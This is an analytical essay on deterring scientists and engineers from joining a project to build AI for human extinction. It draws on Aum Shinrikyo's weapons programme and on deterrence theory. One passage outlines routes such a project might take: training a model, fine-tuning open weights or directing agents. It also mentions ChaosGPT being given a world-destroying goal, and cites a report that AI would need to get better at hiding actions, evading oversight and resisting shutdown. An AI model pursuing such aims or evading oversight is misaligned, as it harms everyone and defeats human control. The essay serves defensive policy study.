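# Deterring the technical specialists an apocalyptic AI project would need to recruit

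## The specialists an apocalyptic AI project would need, and what it means to deter them

An apocalyptic AI project is an organised effort to build or use artificial intelligence, led by people who want, or would welcome, human extinction or the replacement of humanity. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a group that has attempted one. But scholars of terrorism and of existential risk (the risk of events that could end humanity or permanently cripple it) have spent about a decade asking who might try.

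An apocalyptic AI project would depend on leaders, who set its aims, and on specialists, the scientists and engineers who supply technical skill but do not set the aims. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, needed chemists, for example. Threats work poorly on a leader who wants to end the world, because prison or a frozen bank account takes away a future the leader is already trying to abolish. Specialists may have more to lose, which raises the question of whether threats could deter them.

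Deterring specialists matters only if a lack of skill is what holds such groups back, and the history of terrorism suggests that it is. An analysis from GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, concludes that lack of capability has constrained mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation. Planning and carrying out such an attack takes specialised knowledge. The analysis also warns that advanced AI models are beginning to close the gap between motivation and capability, which would weaken any strategy that relies on experts refusing to help.

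### Apocalyptic aims and accepted risks

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology could end humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects some of these statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he is in the AI race because it would go on without him.

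These statements do not make their companies apocalyptic projects, because the companies risk human extinction in pursuit of something else, such as profit, scientific progress or a lead over rivals. If offered a free and reliable way to make the system harmless, the head of such a company would take it, while the leader of an apocalyptic project would refuse. Taking the risk may still be indefensible, as critics argue.

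It is harder for an outsider to tell who wants human extinction and who only accepts the risk of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling over humans for good. He did not prefer that outcome, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. He belongs with those who accept risk, even though his daily work might look identical to a specialist's work on an apocalyptic project. Public statements do not always settle what a leader wants, either. Around the end of November 2026, Amodei rejected the idea that he or Anthropic supports handing control to AI. Williams (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's own writing makes the inference reasonable. Even on Williams's reading, Amodei would be supporting a world that AI governs with humans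 alive in it, which is different from a world without humans.

### Who might want human extinction

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines a doomsday button within everyone's reach and asks who would press it. According to Torres, a person who meant to cause extinction would have to be indifferent to surviving the catastrophe and also "omnicidal", meaning that they want every other human to die. Those conditions exclude most states and most political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Torres sorts the remaining dangers to humanity's future into superintelligent AI itself, individuals with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres also counts people who deliberately program a superintelligence to be hostile as dangerous agents, even though the machine would do the killing. These people are the closest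 the typology comes to an apocalyptic AI project.

Torres found no notable group that had combined suicide with omnicide. Aum taught that its own members would live through Armageddon. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American UFO religion, killed themselves together, but the group attacked nobody else. In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres classified dangerous actors by their aim: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. A cult that wants a war it expects to survive falls outside the strict definition of an apocalyptic project, but it would face much the same recruiting problem, so Aum is useful evidence.

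Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, start from ideology, because a group needs a shared belief where a lone individual needs only a private one. They consider three candidates the most plausible:

- Cathartic utopianism holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow.
- Extreme environmentalism puts the survival of the biosphere above that of humans.
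- Strong negative utilitarianism makes the reduction of suffering the overriding moral aim, so that ending all human life could count as a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it.

They rate the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term. They base this rating mostly on how much expertise and money an attack would take, so it holds only while those barriers remain.

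*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts deliberate killings of all or almost all humans by who intends them: a state, an institution, a small group of individuals or an AI system. In its illustrative story about small groups, some members want revenge for past evils or an end to suffering, and others want to replace humans with AI, which would get a "fresh start" without humanity's flaws. The paper does not estimate how many such people exist.

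Some people argue openly that AI should succeed humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), says they see AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution, and think it wrong to hold down machines that could become our moral superiors, even if humans go extinct. Daniel Faggella calls the goal a "worthy successor" and, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, organised a symposium on the idea in New York. The Turing Award winner Richard Sutton sees nothing sacred in human DNA, according to remarks in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Arguing for this outcome is different from running a project to bring it about.

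Researchers and reporters documented only other kinds of AI-related violence in 2025 and 2026. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) reported on the Islamic State and other militant groups taking up AI. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists propaganda, translation and research into explosives among the uses so far. It also describes an April 2026 attack in which a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home after writing that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

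The closest thing to an attempt is ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment with an early AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *The desire to end the world* reports that its creator explicitly gave it the goal of destroying the world. It did no damage, and its creator had no organisation behind it. A secret project would leave no news reports, but the lack of reports is better evidence against a very large project, which would need thousands of specialised chips, than against a small one.

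### The technical work and three routes through it

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on its weights, which in the largest systems are hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. Developers set them through training, an automated process that compares the model's output with a vast number of examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Fine-tuning is a further, much cheaper round of training that changes how an existing model behaves or adds to its skills. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor what customers do and cut them off. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

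Scher and colleagues emphasise that no one can manually adjust a model's weights to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. An apocalyptic project would face the same difficulty, but how much it mattered would depend on what its leader wanted. A leader seeking extinction by any means might be content with a powerful system that nobody controlled, and Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist could ignore safety guidance. But a leader who wanted an AI successor with particular virtues would need researchers who could instil them.

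The work divides into several jobs, although in a small team one person might do more than one.

| Job | What it contributes | Where a project would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Training design | Chooses the model's structure, size and training method, and tests them cheaply before a large run | Training a leading model |
| Cluster engineering | Keeps thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks and recovers from failures | Training a leading model |
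| Data preparation | Collects, cleans and writes the examples that shape the model's skills | Training a leading model; altering an open-weight one |
| Model alteration | Fine-tunes an existing model and checks that it still works afterwards | Altering an open-weight model |
| Agent integration | Connects a model to software, accounts and equipment, and repairs the connections when they break | Every route |

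Training a leading model demands the most. It takes many thousands of advanced chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). A few chips would take too long. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If each chip manages about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about eight years to do that much computation, while 2,000 would need a little over three weeks. Buying 2,000 at the same price would cost about $60 million. Renting them for a few weeks would cost far less, but the company providing them could notice the project and shut it down.

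A project might avoid that expense by recruiting someone who already works where the chips are. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that insiders would become a significant threat if a radicalised computer scientist could easily build a superintelligence once inside a data centre. They also judge the risk to be lower the more a technology requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and that written instructions do not convey.

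A project that altered an open-weight model could skip the large initial training run, because another organisation has already paid for it. The project would need people who can prepare data and fine-tune models, but far fewer chips. The original developer could not take back the weights once the project had a copy. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase large-scale risks from malicious actors.

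Directing existing agents requires the least knowledge of machine learning, as ChaosGPT showed. The project takes a finished system, sets it a goal and connects it to tools. A company can intervene if the agent runs on its servers, but not if the project uses downloaded weights. The agent may still not be able to do what the leader wants. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, though Axios also pointed to recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own. A project's specialists would have to develop these abilities, or its leaders could wait for the rest of the industry to do so.

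### Deterring a specialist

Some specialists in a project could be believers who share its aim. Others could be hired experts who do not share the aim but work for pay, status or interesting problems. Still others could be unwitting helpers who contribute without knowing the aim.

Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that a group seeking human extinction could rely on many people outside the first category. They argue that in most cases members who act together must all have similar motives, because family obligation, romance or thrill-seeking would rarely lead anyone to accept worldwide destruction. This is persuasive for people who know the group's aim, but it applies much less to an engineer who thinks she is fine-tuning a model for customer service.

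Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what a person expects to follow from it. Writing about nuclear strategy around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two forms of deterrence, both of which also apply to individuals. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty for committing the act. An engineer turns down the job because she expects a prison sentence or a place on a government sanctions list. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed. The engineer turns down the job because she expects the cloud provider to shut off the chips before training finishes, and she does not want to spend two years on a failure.

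Either kind can work without anyone carrying out the threat. Barnett and Scher describe a parallel among states, in which rivals' threats of sabotage could be enough to make countries hold back their AI programmes. One of their main worries is that this arrangement is stable only while countries can see into one another's projects. Deterring individuals raises a similar problem. A specialist who expects to go unnoticed has little reason to fear prosecution, and an unwitting helper does not realise the work is forbidden.

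Unlike deterrence, arrest removes an engineer without persuading anyone, so it works equally well whether or not they feared prison. How much it hurts the project depends on replaceability, or how easily the project can find someone else. Arrest deters only when other people, including the next engineer the project would have approached, hear of it and change their plans.

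## How Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and kept them

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partly blind acupuncturist. He came to teach that the world was about to end, then that only his followers would survive the end, and finally that they should hasten it. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets of roughly $1 billion and a handful of scientists who had made nerve agents.

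*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, second edition 2012, first edition 2011) gives the fullest account of how those scientists saw their work. The team held 25 interviews between 2008 and 2012, 20 of them with two men sentenced to death, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the physician Tomomasa Nakagawa. Prison rules limited each conversation to an hour and forbade recording. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological weapons programme, declined to take part. The prisoners had an obvious motive to say they had only followed orders, but the team found that they often accepted blame.

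Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* relies largely on the same interviews that Danzig's team used, and Bleek worked on the early stages of their project, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report written seven months after the subway attack, is closer to the events but repeats many press claims that the staff could not confirm.

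### Recruits to a religion

Aum's first scientists joined it as a religious movement that offered yoga, meditation and enlightenment, and were not hired to make weapons. Aum recruited heavily on university campuses. Its membership grew from about 1,300 in July 1987 to about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Over roughly the same period, the number who had given up ordinary life to become monks or nuns rose from a few dozen to 390. Nakagawa later wrote that no member, including himself, had imagined killing anyone when they joined, according to *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir*.

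| Recruit | Training | What he gave up | Reason for joining | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics at Osaka University | A research job at Kobe Steel, in 1987 | Bored at work; drawn to Aum's writings on yoga and psychic powers | Head of science and Asahara's chief lieutenant for weapons |
| Seiichi Endo | Veterinary science, then virology at Kyoto University | Postgraduate research related to AIDS, in 1988 | Little documented | Head of the biological programme |
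| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medicine in Kyoto | A hospital post after about a year, in 1989 | Wanted to understand altered states of consciousness that troubled him | Asahara's doctor; helped both weapons programmes |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's degree in chemistry at Tsukuba University | Postgraduate study, which he stopped attending in 1990 | An out-of-body experience during yoga | Aum's most skilled chemist |
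| Ikuo Hayashi | Medicine, as a heart specialist | An established medical career | Little documented | Drugged disobedient members; released sarin in the subway |

Several of these people had excellent outside options, meaning the best job or life available to them if they refused to join or left. Fumihiro Joyu, who became Aum's spokesman, resigned from Japan's space agency after a month. Kiyohide Hayakawa, an engineer who later bought much of the group's equipment, turned down a well-known Tokyo company to keep building up Aum's Osaka branch. Both willingly gave up the kind of career that a government might offer a scientist to keep him out of trouble.

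Tsuchiya's motive for joining Aum is disputed. The Senate staff repeated a newspaper claim that he joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. If that were true, he would have been close to a hired expert, and a good laboratory elsewhere might have kept him out of Aum. Tsuchiya himself said that as a student he was preoccupied with experiences he could not explain, and that in April 1989 a friend took him to an Aum centre, where he felt he had left his body while looking at a photograph of Asahara.

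The order of events favours the religious explanation. Tsuchiya's family confined him in the summer of 1991 to keep him away from the group. According to The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo's power of persuasion* (2015), a young man who had left Aum spent weeks with him, talking for up to ten hours a day. Tsuchiya listened impassively and went back. He became a monk that September and spent the next year on spiritual training. Murai set up a small laboratory for him only in November 1992. The laboratory may well have made life in Aum more attractive later, but it is a poor explanation for why he joined.

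At first, Aum's scientists used their skills for religious purposes. Murai invented headgear that supposedly passed Asahara's brainwaves to the wearer, and Aum rented it out for about $10,000 a month. Endo suggested that converts drink Asahara's blood, and Aum falsely claimed that Kyoto University had found unusual DNA in it. The men around Murai were believers, but they also enjoyed the work. Most had loved science fiction since childhood, and Danzig and colleagues compare their planning sessions with Asahara to children playing in a schoolyard.

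Aum later looked for people with particular skills. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Aum recruited selectively from the armed forces, the police and technology companies, and that police had seized a list of dozens of members who worked for large electronics and chemical firms. These people could supply information or help with burglaries. The small group that made the weapons had joined earlier, through the yoga classes and books.

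### The first crimes and the cost of leaving

In September 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a religious exercise. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion at the time, and Asahara made clear to his senior followers that he wanted the death kept quiet. No one objected. Murai and two others burned the body, which was a crime under Japanese law, though minor compared with Aum's later crimes.

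The dead man's friend Shuji Taguchi knew about the cover-up. When he decided to leave in February 1989, Asahara had him tied up in a shipping container and sent five men, including Murai, to ask whether he still meant to go. He did, and they strangled him on Asahara's orders. One of the five later testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed that somebody else would speak up if something was wrong.

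That November Asahara sent six men to kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families. One of them was Nakagawa, who had been a monk for barely two months. They murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son. A few days later Asahara gathered the killers, and a senior aide, who did not mention Sakamoto's name, read aloud the part of the criminal code that covered what they had done, for which the penalty was death.

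Deterrence by punishment is supposed to work by making people aware of the penalty before they act, but Asahara made his followers aware of it afterwards, when it gave them a reason to stay. A man who left would be leaving the only people who shared his interest in silence, and a man who confessed could expect to hang, so harsher penalties made it easier for Asahara to keep his followers.

The murders left Nakagawa nervous and depressed, and Murai reported it. Asahara locked Nakagawa for a month in a cell just large enough to lie down in, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told his interviewers that he came out mentally stable and trusting Asahara more. When they asked whether the violence that followed had ever troubled him, he said that, unfortunately, it had not.

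Even a member who had committed no crime would have found it hard to leave. Monks and nuns had to cut off their families and give Aum everything they owned, so anyone who left had no savings and perhaps nowhere to sleep. According to the Senate staff, Aum's "home affairs ministry" also kidnapped and tortured runaways. In December 1994 members attacked an 83-year-old man with the nerve agent VX because he had sheltered five people who had left. A month later they used VX on Hiroyuki Nagaoka, who had campaigned to get his son and other parents' children out.

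Some members still left. Aum's party ran 25 candidates in the February 1990 parliamentary election, and many monks left the communes to campaign. Some quit after this contact with ordinary life and went home. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of Sakamoto's killers, ran off with $1.5 million of Aum's money around the same time and later bargained with Asahara to keep part of it in return for his silence. Nagaoka's son, the young man who had tried to persuade Tsuchiya, later helped more than 30 others leave. He credited his own escape to his parents and said that some members had no family to go back to.

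These cases suggest that how hard it was to leave depended a good deal on what a member had done. The campaigners could go home because most of them had nothing to hide, but Okazaki had taken part in a murder. In February 1990 he anonymously sent the police a map showing where the killers had buried the Sakamotos' son, but he did not admit his own part until 1995. For people in his position, a promise of leniency might have mattered more than a job.

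### The pause of 1990

Aum won no seats in the election. Asahara concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving, and his closest followers began trying to make a biological toxin and then a chemical weapon. They did the chemical work on newly bought land in Namino, a village in southern Japan. Local residents objected to the newcomers, and in October 1990 police arrested three of Aum's leaders on suspicion of buying the land fraudulently.

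The police did not know that the site had weapons facilities, but Aum's leaders assumed a raid was coming and dismantled everything, including the biological equipment. The three suspects spent about 50 days in custody, and the legal battle with the village then took up much of the leadership's time. The weapons programmes stopped because the same few people ran them.

They started again in 1992. Nakagawa could attribute the timing only to Asahara's mood. Danzig and colleagues found no case in which the risk of punishment weakened Aum's commitment to these weapons, but several in which fear of the police changed what it did. In 1993, for instance, the group moved the work to the countryside after neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building in Tokyo and the police came to ask about it.

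The arrests of 1990 disrupted the project, in the sense set out earlier, but did not deter its scientists. None of the three people in custody was a laboratory scientist, and no scientist is known to have resigned. The fraud case had nothing to do with weapons, yet it delayed the project by more than a year, mainly because Aum's leaders greatly overestimated what the police knew.

### How Tsuchiya came to make sarin

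Tsuchiya's first laboratory work seems to have involved drugs for religious rituals. In June 1993 Murai told him that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons and asked him to work out how to identify the chemicals. This led to a request for a small amount of sarin as a reference sample. Tsuchiya said he ordered what he needed openly, through companies publicly linked to Aum, because he did not think he was doing anything illegal.

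He had a point about the law, at least. Japan did not then prohibit making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute Aum just for producing sarin, even after they had evidence of it. A chemist who wondered in 1993 whether he could go to prison for making sarin would have found no specific offence that covered it.

Murai then ordered about 70 tonnes. Tsuchiya recalled that he was unwilling, but could not turn away the assistants Murai assigned him because they all outranked him. He also said he did not know how Aum meant to use what he made. But 70 tonnes is far too much for a reference sample, so by this stage he must at least have had reason to doubt the original story. In court he described a different rationale, that chemical weapons would deter a powerful army from attacking Aum.

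He is hard to classify because he believed in Asahara and knew he was making a nerve agent but, if his account is accurate, did not know about the planned attacks. Even a believer may not have been told what the leader intends.

Members further from the centre knew less. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen insiders personally carried out the crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing it, for example by staffing the production sites. About 100 followers worked on the main sarin plant. Danzig's team concluded that nearly everyone outside the inner circle was at least partly unaware of the weapons programmes, or had accepted that the programmes were for self-defence.

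### Why the chemists got further than the biologists

All of Aum's biological attacks failed. Its chemical attacks often failed too, but sarin killed people in two cities. Part of the reason is that Endo, the microbiologist, lacked the talent Tsuchiya had as a chemist. Danzig and colleagues think the difference between the two fields mattered more. A trained chemist could learn much of what he needed from published work, whereas growing and preserving unfamiliar microbes depends heavily on tacit knowledge. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says the biological work needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

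Endo lacked a hands-on feel for bacteria, which Aum asked him to work with, because he had trained on viruses. Both fall under microbiology, but experience with one does not carry over easily to the other. A professor at Endo's old university told the interviewers that a skilled colleague had spent six months at a leading laboratory learning a single technique.

Chemists also found out sooner whether their work had succeeded, because they could test a product within hours. A biological failure had several possible causes and took much longer to diagnose. When an attack harmed nobody, Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others suspected the bacteria. Aum could not ask an outside expert without giving itself away.

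Rank made matters worse, because an organisation that promotes people for devotion can ignore expertise it already has. Endo had a high position because of his religious standing and his success at raising money, and he kept his programme through repeated failures. Tsuchiya was junior and had little say over how others used his work. When he complained to Murai in April 1994 that less competent colleagues had adopted an inferior method, Murai reprimanded him sharply and the method stayed in use.

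Aum needed secrecy, so it chose whichever trusted member came closest to fitting the job, where a company would have advertised for a bacteriologist. Danzig's team expect other terrorist groups to face the same trade-off between secrecy and skill, unless a government sponsors them. The need for secrecy also limited who could replace a specialist. Aum had thousands of members and plenty of money, but anyone replacing Tsuchiya had to be both a good chemist and deeply trusted, and there cannot have been many such people.

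Bleek attributes Aum's biological failure only partly to missing tacit knowledge. Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and it would have faced several other obstacles if it had. More skilled laboratory staff might have removed one obstacle but left the others.

### The Russian engineer Aum could not hire

Tsuchiya's success in the laboratory did not carry over to the factory. Of the four men who studied large-scale production, only one had worked in a chemical plant, for a year at a plant of a different type. The factory had leaks and a serious accident in July 1994. Japan's Ministry of Justice says that Aum nearly completed the factory and put it into operation, but Danzig's team, after further interviews, concluded that it never produced finished sarin.

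In the autumn of 1994 Joyu tried and failed to recruit a Russian chemical engineer who had experience making sarin. This is the clearest case of Aum trying to recruit a specialist purely for his skill. The timing was good for Aum, since the Soviet Union had collapsed three years earlier and the group had money to spend and contacts in Russia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Russia was Aum's largest base, with perhaps 30,000 or more followers, and confirmed that one of them worked at the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre. According to a Russian newspaper, Aum's application forms asked newcomers which subjects they wanted to pursue, and physics, chemistry and biology were the most popular.

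Nobody has established why the attempt failed. The engineers whom Joyu approached may have feared prosecution, disliked the cult, doubted that it would pay or never received a serious offer, so it would be wrong to count this as a success for deterrence. It does show that a rich organisation with thousands of local supporters could not simply hire the experienced person it needed.

Documents seem to have been easier to get. The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo data on sarin gas came from Russia* (1997) reported testimony from Yoshihiro Inoue, Aum's former intelligence chief, that the group had Russian papers on sarin production by spring 1994. Inoue did not work on production and was unsure whether the papers had helped. Nakagawa repeatedly denied that Aum had benefited from Russian help. If Inoue was right, Aum had the papers for most of 1994 and still could not make the factory work, which would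 fit the view that it lacked experience more than information.

### Attacks, arrests and executions

In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges it expected to rule against it in a land dispute. Eight people died. The police focused on a local man who was himself a victim. On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's main compound. Aum's leaders ordered their stocks destroyed, and Nakagawa and others spent weeks getting rid of them.

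Police planned to search the group's facilities as early as 22 March, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). The Senate staff learned that followers in the armed forces had warned Aum. The leaders decided to attack first. Tsuchiya helped hurriedly make a new batch of sarin, and on 20 March five men, including Hayashi, released it on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people and injured thousands.

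Police pressure in those months therefore drove Aum to attack when it did, but it also left the attackers with much weaker sarin than they had used in Matsumoto. Danzig's team believe a fully prepared attack would have killed far more people. A government that frightens such a group without being ready to arrest its members may cause it to attack sooner.

Japanese police arrested about 400 members after the subway attack. A knifeman killed Murai in April 1995, before he could stand trial. But the Senate staff found five months later that Aum was still winning converts in Japan and had not lost a large part of its membership there. In Russia, where the authorities banned it, membership fell steeply. Arrests and horrifying publicity were therefore not enough to stop people in Japan from joining the religion, whose followers had included Aum's chemists. The staff counted followers of every kind,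 so we cannot tell from their figures whether a chemist would still have agreed to work for Aum.

Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers, including Tsuchiya, Endo, Nakagawa and Hayakawa, in July 2018, more than 23 years after the attack. Hayashi, who had confessed early and helped investigators, received a life sentence. The executions came too late to influence people who had joined between 1987 and 1991. But several of them had known since 1989 that they could be executed, because Asahara's aide had read this out to them.

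### How far one case can be trusted

There is little sign that Aum's scientists feared punishment, but they had little reason to. Danzig describes the police pursuit of the group as "remarkably lax". Japan's police forces were fragmented and wary of interfering with a registered religion, and for more than five years they failed to charge anyone with the Sakamoto murders, even though there was an Aum badge at the scene. Tsuchiya may not have faced a serious risk of prison until it was too late to matter, so his case doesn't show whether such a risk would have deterred him.

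Danzig's team also spoke mainly to men who had joined, stayed and taken part, but the people who did not join would be most useful to a study of deterrence. Nobody has surveyed the science students who attended one of Asahara's campus lectures and went home, or asked the Russian engineers why they did not come. If the thought of what their families or the police would do had deterred nine out of ten suitable chemists, the surviving record would look much the same.

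Aum's scientists joined to seek enlightenment, not to end the world, and several had already killed for Asahara by the time he wanted mass murder. A project that announced its aim at the outset would face recruits' objections much earlier, and one that hid its aim from hired experts might never need their devotion. In *Globally Aum*, Reader judges that this fairly small religion has had more global influence than any other Japanese religious movement of the modern era, chiefly on strategy and policy. That is a lot of influence for a single eccentric group, whose case shows that well-trained people with good careers will sometimes make weapons for mass murder, but not how many would.

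## How a specialist weighs joining, and why a leader weighs it differently

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that deterrence could do little against terrorists, who were willing to die and had no country that could be attacked in return. Researchers who disagreed pointed out that a large attack depends on many people besides the bomber, most of whom have more to lose.

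### Roles in a violent group

*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) divided al-Qaeda into leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers, preachers and the communities that supported them. Osama bin Laden may have felt he had nothing to lose, but his wealthy donors had fortunes, families and reputations. Even foot soldiers willing to die in a successful attack did not want to die in a futile one.

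Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, developed this into a theory. They measure a person's motivation by how much he values the group's political goals compared with his life, freedom, property and social standing. The less motivated he is, the more a threat to those other things will affect him. Their main example is the financier. They argue that governments should work hard to find a group's backers after an attack, even if doing so causes some diplomatic harm, because punishing them also frightens future backers.

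*Deterrence Today* (Dunn, 2007) applied similar reasoning to nuclear and biological terrorism. Dunn, a former US arms control official, listed technical experts among the "aiders and abettors" of an attack, along with the people who handle money and logistics. He thought threats of punishment would do little to influence al-Qaeda's leaders but might be an important way to influence the people who helped them. He wanted every country to have laws for prosecuting or extraditing such helpers, and he wanted governments to announce that they were sharing intelligence so that helpers would expect to be found out.

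Dunn offers little evidence about scientists in particular. He mentions German scientists who stopped helping Egypt build ballistic missiles in the early 1960s after a series of bombings targeted them. But those scientists worked for a government, and they feared being assassinated rather than prosecuted.

Trager and Zagorcheva think financiers can be deterred, but it is an inference that specialists can be deterred in the same way. A financier can send money and go back to his ordinary life, while a scientist may spend years working beside the leader, as Aum's chemists did, and become more devoted to him. But an engineer who joined for the salary has a career to lose and no more reason than a financier to die for the project.

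### A simple model of the decision

Suppose that a specialist joins a project if

pV + w > qL + a

On the left, p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is the value the specialist places on its success, and w is the reward of the work itself, including pay, status and interest. On the right, q is the chance of capture, L is the loss from capture, and a is the value of the outside option. The specialist therefore refuses once q rises above (pV + w − a) / L.

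Let w be 10, a be 6 and L be 40. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between people mean anything.

| Specialist | V | p | L | Refuses if the chance of capture exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired expert | 0 | Any | 40 | 0.10 |
| Believer who is hopeful about the project | 1,000 | 0.05 | 40 | 1.35, so never refuses |
| Believer who doubts the project will work | 1,000 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.35 |
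| Doubtful believer who expects the world to end soon | 1,000 | 0.01 | 8 | 1.75, so never refuses |

The hired expert gains only 4 units by joining, so a 10% chance of losing 40 cancels her gain. For the hopeful believer, a 5% chance of something worth 1,000 adds 50 units, which is more than he would lose even if capture were certain. Deterrence by punishment can work on him once deterrence by denial has lowered his estimate of success. If he comes to think the chance is only 1%, the cause adds just 10 units, and a 35% chance of capture is enough to stop him.

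The last row describes a believer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will last long enough to punish him. His expected loss from capture falls from 40 to 8, so even certain capture would not deter him. The same belief makes an ordinary career worth less to him, since most of its rewards lie in the future. If the value of this outside option falls in the same proportion, from 6 to 1.2, he is even harder to deter.

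A hired expert might also expect the world to end soon, perhaps because she thinks another company's AI will kill everyone anyway. If she is paid now and discounts prison and her career in the same way, she gains 8.8 units by joining and risks only 8, so no threat of punishment deters her either. But a believer who expects the end whatever he does may see less reason to help cause it, unless his religion requires him to hasten it, as in Aum.

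Setting V at zero is reasonable for a hired expert who does not know the aim or is sure the project will fail. If she knows the aim, wants to live and thinks the project might work, V is negative. At V = −1,000 and p = 0.01, joining is worth nothing to her, so she takes the outside job even without a threat. Persuading people that the project is hopeless could therefore discourage a believer but reassure a hired expert that she can take the money without helping to kill anyone.

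In the model, a better alternative to joining also helps deter the hired expert. Raising the value of her outside option from 6 to 8 halves the chance of capture needed to deter her, just as doubling the penalty would. At 10, no threat is needed to deter her. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, complain that criminologists have too often ignored the rewards of crime and the costs and rewards of obeying the law. Tyler (2024) reports in *Perceptual Deterrence* that workplace research has found incentives influence people more than sanctions do.

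### A leader's position

The same inequality applies to a leader, but the numbers are more extreme. He chose the aim, so he probably values success at least as much as any believer does. His outside option is poor, because few ordinary jobs would give him devoted followers.

Punishment may also add little to the danger a leader already faces. Dunn argues that because the United States was already trying to capture al-Qaeda's leaders for ordinary bombings, using a nuclear weapon would hardly have increased their personal risk.

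For highly motivated groups, Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening the group's goals instead of its members' lives. For instance, the US and Philippine governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group, on the understanding that it would lose these gains if it cooperated with al-Qaeda. Such a bargain requires an outcome that both sides prefer to open conflict. Separatists might settle for autonomy, but a government has no similar compromise to offer a group that wants human extinction.

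Deterrence by denial is more likely to work. Dunn observed that al-Qaeda's leaders kept to methods that had worked, and he hoped that making nuclear and biological weapons look unreliable would confine them to bombs and guns. A leader who wants everyone dead can't fall back on bombs and guns, because they will never achieve his aim. But he might postpone the attempt or switch to another technology, as Aum turned to sarin after its biological weapons failed.

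A leader can also distort a specialist's estimates of p and q by exaggerating the chance of success or playing down the risk of arrest. He can misrepresent the project's purpose too, as Murai did when he told Tsuchiya that Aum needed to defend itself against chemical attack. To deter specialists, a government therefore has to get them information that the leader has good reason to hide.

### Before and after a specialist commits

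Trager and Zagorcheva treat an attack as the end of a long process. By their account, Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 11 attacks in 1996, and he and his associates spent the next five years arranging money, visas and flying lessons. Trager and Zagorcheva want governments to threaten retaliation for early steps in this process. These steps are often the hardest to detect, but at that stage nobody knows whether the attack will succeed, so a lighter penalty or a lower chance of capture can be enough to deter people.

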